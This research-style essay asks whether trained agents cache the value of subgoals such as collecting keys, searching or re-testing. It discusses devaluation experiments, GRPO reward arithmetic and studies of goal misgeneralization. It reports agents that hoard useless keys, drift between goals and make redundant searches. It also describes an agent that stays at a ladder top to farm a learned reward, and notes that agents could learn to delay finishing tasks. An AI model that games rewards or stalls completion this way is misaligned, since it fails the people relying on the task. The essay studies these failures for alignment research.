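In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) describe a different kind of subgoal. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake and who has run out of cocoa powder. The baker cares about getting cocoa only as far as it helps with the cake. The baker will try not to smash the eggs while rushing to the shop, because the cake needs eggs too, and would have no reason to buy cocoa if the recipe stopped requiring it. Similarly, a chef who wants a restaurant to succeed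 has reason to leave clean plates and counter space for the other chefs instead of hoarding them.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument is about what it means to pursue something as a means, and they do not claim that trained agents have such goals. They suggest training a system to work with many copies of itself on shared tasks and seeing what happens. If capable agents derive their subgoals this way, they should drop a search or a login once they know it will not help.

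Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, objected that pursuing money is fine until it overrides the ends it was supposed to serve. An agent therefore needs to be able to stop or change a subgoal without supervising it constantly. This suggests an intermediate view, in which agents drop most subgoals that no longer help but tend to keep pursuing some of them. Checking whether a subgoal still helps takes computation, so an agent might rarely check one that has nearly always helped.

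Cushman and Morris (2015) found evidence that people, too, can select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. An agent that does this might plan an efficient route to a key it has no use for. Skilful planning towards a subgoal therefore does not show that the agent has worked out whether the subgoal is worth reaching.

### Where a cached value could reside

Actor-critic methods train two functions together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state. After each action, the algorithm calculates how much better or worse things turned out than the critic expected:

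δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If δ is positive, the action becomes more likely. Suppose the critic values holding a key at 0.729 and the state before it at 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, picking up the key gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.4, or about 0.26. This makes the agent more likely to pick up keys, even though it has not yet opened a chest in that run. If someone secretly empties the chests, the critic will continue to reinforce picking up keys until its estimates adjust.

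The critic usually doesn't help choose actions after training. In that case, a trained agent's attraction to keys would have to be encoded in the actor's weights.

GRPO compares a group of attempts by their final scores and has no critic, so any caching must lie in the policy's weights, either as a simple tendency to take a step or as a representation of value that influences the choice. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) provides some evidence that a policy can hold such a representation. The study examined a language model before and after training in a maze with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. After training, the model's internal activity better predicted the reward still to come, and its behaviour depended more strongly on that activity.

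However, this signal also depended on wording. Swapping the sentence that announced an outcome reversed 70% of the difference between the readings after good and bad outcomes. The signal could therefore partly be a response to the words describing a situation, not just a stored value for it. This matters for any test that tells an agent in writing that something has become worthless.

### How reward strengthens or weakens a step

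In a simple version of GRPO, the average update to an agent's tendency to search is proportional to:

p(1 − p)(S₁ − S₀)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent searches, S₁ is the average score of attempts that include a search, and S₀ is the average score of the rest. Suppose the agent searches in half of its attempts at a task, succeeds in 80% of those attempts and 40% of the others, and loses 0.05 from its score for each search. The update is 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.4) = 0.0875, so searching becomes more likely. The same calculation applies to getting a password or any other form of access.

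Individual updates vary widely around this average, because GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit.

On a task where searching makes no difference to success, the update is 0.25 × (−0.05) = −0.0125. If searching did not lower the score, the update would be 0. Training on tasks where a step is useless therefore makes the agent less likely to take it only if the step lowers the score, for example because the developers penalize long attempts or limit the number of actions.

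With these figures, seven tasks in which searching is useless cancel the effect of one in which it helps. An agent that cannot tell the two kinds of task apart will learn to search in all of them if searching helps in more than one task in eight. An agent that can tell them apart may instead learn to search on a cue, such as a mention of recent news in the question. It will then skip useless searches without calculating the value of a search. To detect fresh planning, an experiment has to make the step useless in a way the agent never encountered in training.

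Strong tendencies are also slow to weaken. When an agent searches 99% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 when it searches half the time, so the update is about 25 times smaller. There is also a 92% chance that all eight attempts in a group include a search, in which case GRPO has no attempt without a search to compare them with. These effects alone could make a step hard to unlearn.

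This calculation depends on how much the step helps the agent as it currently is, so reward does not automatically strengthen information gathering, even in tasks that call for it. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes models that had to ask for information and were rewarded for the final outcome. Their rewards rose during training, but their ability to choose informative questions levelled off or declined. The agents made poor use of the answers, so asking good questions did little to increase their reward. Informative questions were much more closely related to reward when hand-written rules or a frontier model kept track of what the answers implied.

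The same calculation helps with a disagreement about what training eventually produces. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an essay on whether training produces agents with a single fixed goal, accepts that shards are a real stage in an agent's development but argues that sufficiently varied training would eventually remove any goal that distracts from reward, with the most distracting goals disappearing fastest. A critic replied in the comments that an agent with a different goal might perform just as well during training, in which case training would not select against it. The calculation supports part of each argument. Distractions that reduce reward should fade, but a useless search that doesn't affect reward gives the algorithm nothing to correct.

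### The devaluation test

Psychologists use devaluation to distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unattractive. They test whether the rat still presses the lever, delivering no food so that it cannot learn from the result. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), rats press less after moderate training or in complex tasks, but tend to keep pressing after extensive training. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explained this difference by proposing that one system plans, another uses cached values, and the one with the more certain estimates controls behaviour.

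We can apply the same test to a key. Suppose an agent that holds the key needs three steps to reach a chest, and opening the chest on the next step earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the key is worth:

0.9³ × 1 = 0.729

The experimenter then empties the chest and informs the agent. An agent that plans afresh calculates 0.9³ × 0 = 0, whereas an agent that relies on its cache still values the key at 0.729. An agent with a sticky subgoal might fall in between:

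w × 0.729 + (1 − w) × 0

If *w*, the weight on the cached value, is 0.2, the key is worth about 0.15. The agent might pick up a key close to its path but would not make a long detour for it. The experimenter can therefore estimate the strength of a cached value by varying how far out of its way the agent must go to reach the key.

If nobody tells the agent that the chest is empty, it has to find out for itself. Suppose its learning rate is 0.5 and it updates each state's value once per run. On the first run, only the state beside the chest loses value. The key's value stays at 0.729 for three runs and falls to about 0.68 on the fourth. A planner could revise the key's value after seeing the empty chest once.

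An agent can pass this test without planning. *Predictive representations* discusses an intermediate method called the successor representation, which stores how much the agent can expect to visit each later state. For the key, it would store 0.729 for opening the chest and multiply this by the chest's current reward, so the key's value falls to 0 when the reward does. But if the chest is full and the experimenter blocks the way to it, the stored 0.729 is out of date, so the agent overvalues the key. A planner that knows about the blockage calculates 0. Researchers therefore need to change the route as well as the reward.

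Long training does not reliably create habits even in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by training them far more than the task required, and failed each time.

An agent might also keep fetching a useless key because it never learned what the key was for. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to give rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did. After learning that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than healthy participants did, but they also knew less about which response produced which outcome. Researchers should therefore test an agent's knowledge separately.

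### Agents that collect useless keys

The best-known example of a subgoal that outlasts its usefulness comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022). The researchers trained agents in a maze game that rewarded only opening chests, and opening a chest used up one key. During training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents collected many more keys than they could use.

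Each surplus key was worthless, so this resembles a devaluation test, except that the agents could not be told about the change in words. Gathering spare keys is consistent with a cached value for keys but doesn't prove there was one, because an agent that had learned to expect plenty of chests might also have gathered them by planning from that mistaken belief. These were also small agents trained from scratch on a single game.

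In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test on a language model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through small mazes that it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in 17% of runs.

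The large drop shows that the model's behaviour depended heavily on whether the key was useful. A purely cached attraction to keys would have persisted without the door. The remaining 17% could reflect a weak cached value, and 75% of the model's mistaken moves in these mazes were towards the key. But fewer than 3% of its moves were mistakes, and we would expect some of those to be towards the key by chance.

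In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the 50% we would expect if it had no preference between the routes. Collecting the key added no steps, so even slight uncertainty about the rules would also lead a planner to take it. The prompt may have created that uncertainty by explaining what keys and doors do. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical maze without a key. With about 100 pairs of runs, a difference this size could easily be chance.

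Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its bias would come from imitation, and reward need not have strengthened it. They tested only one finished model, so they could not separate these explanations. A useful follow-up would replace the key with an unfamiliar object that does the same thing.

The Sokoban agents described earlier are easier to interpret because they had no human text to imitate. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agents wait before starting, most of their early planning loops disappeared, so the agents adjusted without further training. They may have learned to loop only while their plan was unsettled. That would be more flexible than a fixed habit, but it would not require them to calculate the value of each loop.

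Language models could also hold on to a subgoal because their earlier text is still in their context. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, asked agents to state their goals after they had switched between two goals. Those that had drifted almost always described a mixture of the two. For example, an agent might say it wanted a portfolio with both profitable stocks and low-emission stocks. The conversation itself could be keeping the old goal active, even though the result looks like a sticky subgoal. Starting a new conversation would remove a tendency that depends on the earlier text, but not one stored in the weights.

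### Needless searches and repeated checks

Language-model agents often search more than they need to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that when developers left out rewards for efficiency, the model made many redundant queries, some nearly identical, and its accuracy did not improve.

Such behaviour shows that training did not teach the agent when to stop searching, which is compatible with either position. Searching could have become attractive in its own right. A simpler explanation, based on the calculation above, is that searching helps with some questions and, without a penalty, nothing discourages it on the others.

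Searches that look redundant may also be part of an effective strategy. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes an agent trained in two stages, the first of which rewarded it for retrieving documents that contained the answer. This was in effect a pseudo-reward for a recurring subgoal. When the researchers subtracted 0.2 from the score of any attempt with a duplicate or invalid query, the agent behaved more consistently but performed worse overall. The penalty appeared to make it less able to find everything it needed. The penalty also didn't depend on the number of bad queries, so an attempt with nine good queries and one duplicate lost as much as an attempt with only duplicates.

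Repeated checking is just as ambiguous. If an agent is 98% sure that a repair works, and it loses 1 point for a mistake and 0.01 for running a test, testing saves it an average of 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 points, even though the test will find nothing 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues observed Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly testing repairs that were already correct. It may have been responding sensibly to its uncertainty, but its training may also have rewarded thoroughness, or it may have picked up the common advice to check everything twice.

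Agents sometimes repeat a step for reasons unrelated to the value of checking. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which an agent estimates the height of blocks and can measure them as many times as it likes. Each additional measurement is less likely than the last to change the estimate, so the number of measurements might indicate how committed the agent is to the goal. But language models can also get stuck repeating the same output, and the count cannot distinguish this from deliberate persistence.

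Some evidence suggests that checking is flexible. As described in the previous section, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed its finished changes much less often at low effort than at extra high effort. A strong cached value for reviewing would probably have led to more reviews at low effort, although a model may rely on different habits when it has less room to think.

### Direct tests on language models

*CogBench* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for language models, uses the two-step task described earlier to measure how far a model's choices reflect planning. Each first choice leads to its usual second stage 70% of the time. Schulz and Scheuber report that in a similar text-based task, GPT-3 showed signs of planning with a model of which actions led to which outcomes.

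These tests measure how a model uses information from the current conversation, since the rewards appear in the prompt and the model's weights stay the same. They do not show whether reinforcement learning left a cached value in the weights. A model that planned well in the two-step task could still have a strong trained tendency to search before editing.

Imitation is another difficulty, because many published papers describe how people tend to play the two-step task. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices from psychology experiments, also did well on a version with a different story. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes what Centaur's results on this task show about how it works. A model trained to predict human choices could reproduce the pattern that planning creates without planning in the same way.

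A devaluation test on an agent trained by reward would be more informative. Schulz and Scheuber designed such an experiment but did not run it. They wanted to find out whether compulsive behaviour comes from strong habits or from weak control by goals, but the design also suits the study of recurring subgoals. They also audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text had tested whether the model was merely extrapolating from descriptions in its training text.

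### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would follow one step from the start of training until after the step stopped being useful. The step could be running an invented command that unlocks the files an agent needs for a task. Because nobody has written about the command, human text would give the model no direct reason to use it.

Researchers would start with identical copies of a language model and train them differently. One copy would receive no reinforcement learning with the command. A second would train briefly on tasks that require it, and a third for much longer. A fourth would use the command as often as the third and receive the same rewards, but those rewards would not depend on using it. Comparing the third and fourth copies would separate the effect of the command's usefulness from the effect of practice.

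The test tasks would vary whether the command was useful and what it cost:

- **Usefulness.** In some tasks, the agent would need the command. In others, a message would inform it that the files were already open, that they were empty, or that a fault prevented it from reading them. Training would have included none of these messages.
- **Stated cost.** Using the command would cost nothing, or 1%, 10% or 50% of the reward for the task.

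The agents would receive no feedback during the tests, so they could not learn from them. After each run, the researchers would ask the agent whether the command could have helped. If it answered wrongly, its choice might reflect confusion about the message instead of a cached value. With 1,000 runs in each condition, the researchers could measure a rate of about 10% to within roughly two percentage points.

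The costs matter because a planner has no reason to avoid a useless command that is free. The clearest evidence of caching would be an agent that paid a stated cost to use the command and then correctly answered that it could not have helped. The competing views make these predictions:

| View | When the command is useless and costs 1% | When it is useless and costs 50% | Effect of longer training |
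|---|---|---|---|
| Useful steps gain a pull of their own | Frequent use | Less use, but more than in the untrained copy | More useless use |
| Agents derive subgoals afresh | Almost no use | Almost no use | Little or none |
| Some subgoals become sticky | Occasional use | Almost no use | More useless use at low cost |

The researchers could test for imitation by repeating the experiment with a familiar command, such as one for searching files. If the agents wasted effort only on the familiar command, the habit would probably come from text. The researchers could also use what Schulz and Scheuber call a told copy, a copy of the model from before the training that reads a written account of the training history instead of going through it. If the told copy used the command as often as the trained model, reading about the history would be enough to explain the result. The researchers would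 first need to check that the model could use such a description in another task.

Finally, the researchers could resume training on tasks where the command was useless and using it reduced the reward. A cached value should then decline, though perhaps slowly if the agent almost always used the command. They could also look inside the network for the mechanism that triggers the command and switch that mechanism off. If the agent then stopped using the command where it was useless but kept using it where it was needed, it would have separate mechanisms for habit and planning. Schulz and Scheuber caution that this only works if researchers can tell the two mechanisms apart, but they consider behaviour alone weak evidence because an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways.

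### When the reward function mixes means with ends

Fresh planning does not protect an agent whose reward function pays for a useful step directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that combine the true reward with the value of each state:

mixed reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

β sets how much reward and value are mixed, and rescaling the result or adding a constant makes no difference. The true reward for holding a key may be zero or negative even though its value is high, because the key leads to a reward later. A mixed reward function therefore rewards the agent for holding the key.

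Marklund and colleagues use a simple example to show how much harm this can do. An agent starts in an ordinary state that earns 0, passes through an instrumental state that earns −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the start. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent spends an average of 98 steps in the ordinary state each time. A full cycle then takes 100 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 a step. The agent can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely, which earns −1 a step and is the worst possible result.

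Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives a reward of 1 for each step in the instrumental state. The full cycle yields 0.21 per step, but staying in the instrumental state yields 1, so an agent that maximizes this reward never goes on to the goal. With these figures, a mix of 93% true reward and 7% value is enough to produce this behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however small, has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

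This is possible because in this environment the agent cannot visit the rewarding state often, and it can stay in or return to a state that has high value but little true reward. The theorem covers only this example, although Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely.

Marklund and colleagues also explain how a reward function can become mixed without anyone intending it. Developers often learn a reward function by asking people to choose between two short recordings of an agent, and people take the future into account when they choose. Suppose neither recording contains any reward, but one ends with the agent holding a key worth 0.729 and the other ends with it holding nothing. Under their model of human choice, people prefer the first recording 67% of the time. A standard learning method treats this preference as based only on rewards within the recordings, so it learns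 a reward function in which holding the key is itself worth 0.729 more.

Other researchers saw similar behavior in an agent they trained with a learned reward function on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and the reward.

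Many tasks for language-model agents have the same two features: the task usually ends on completion, and the agent can repeat searches and tests. A developer who rewards every search or passing test could therefore teach an agent to delay finishing. Further training might correct a cached value, but it would not correct this, because the reward function would still reward the delay. One remedy is to reward each kind of progress only once. Another, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), rewards progress without changing which policy is best. In the simplest case, the agent earns a bonus when it moves to a more valuable state and loses the bonus if it returns, so it gains nothing by going back and forth.
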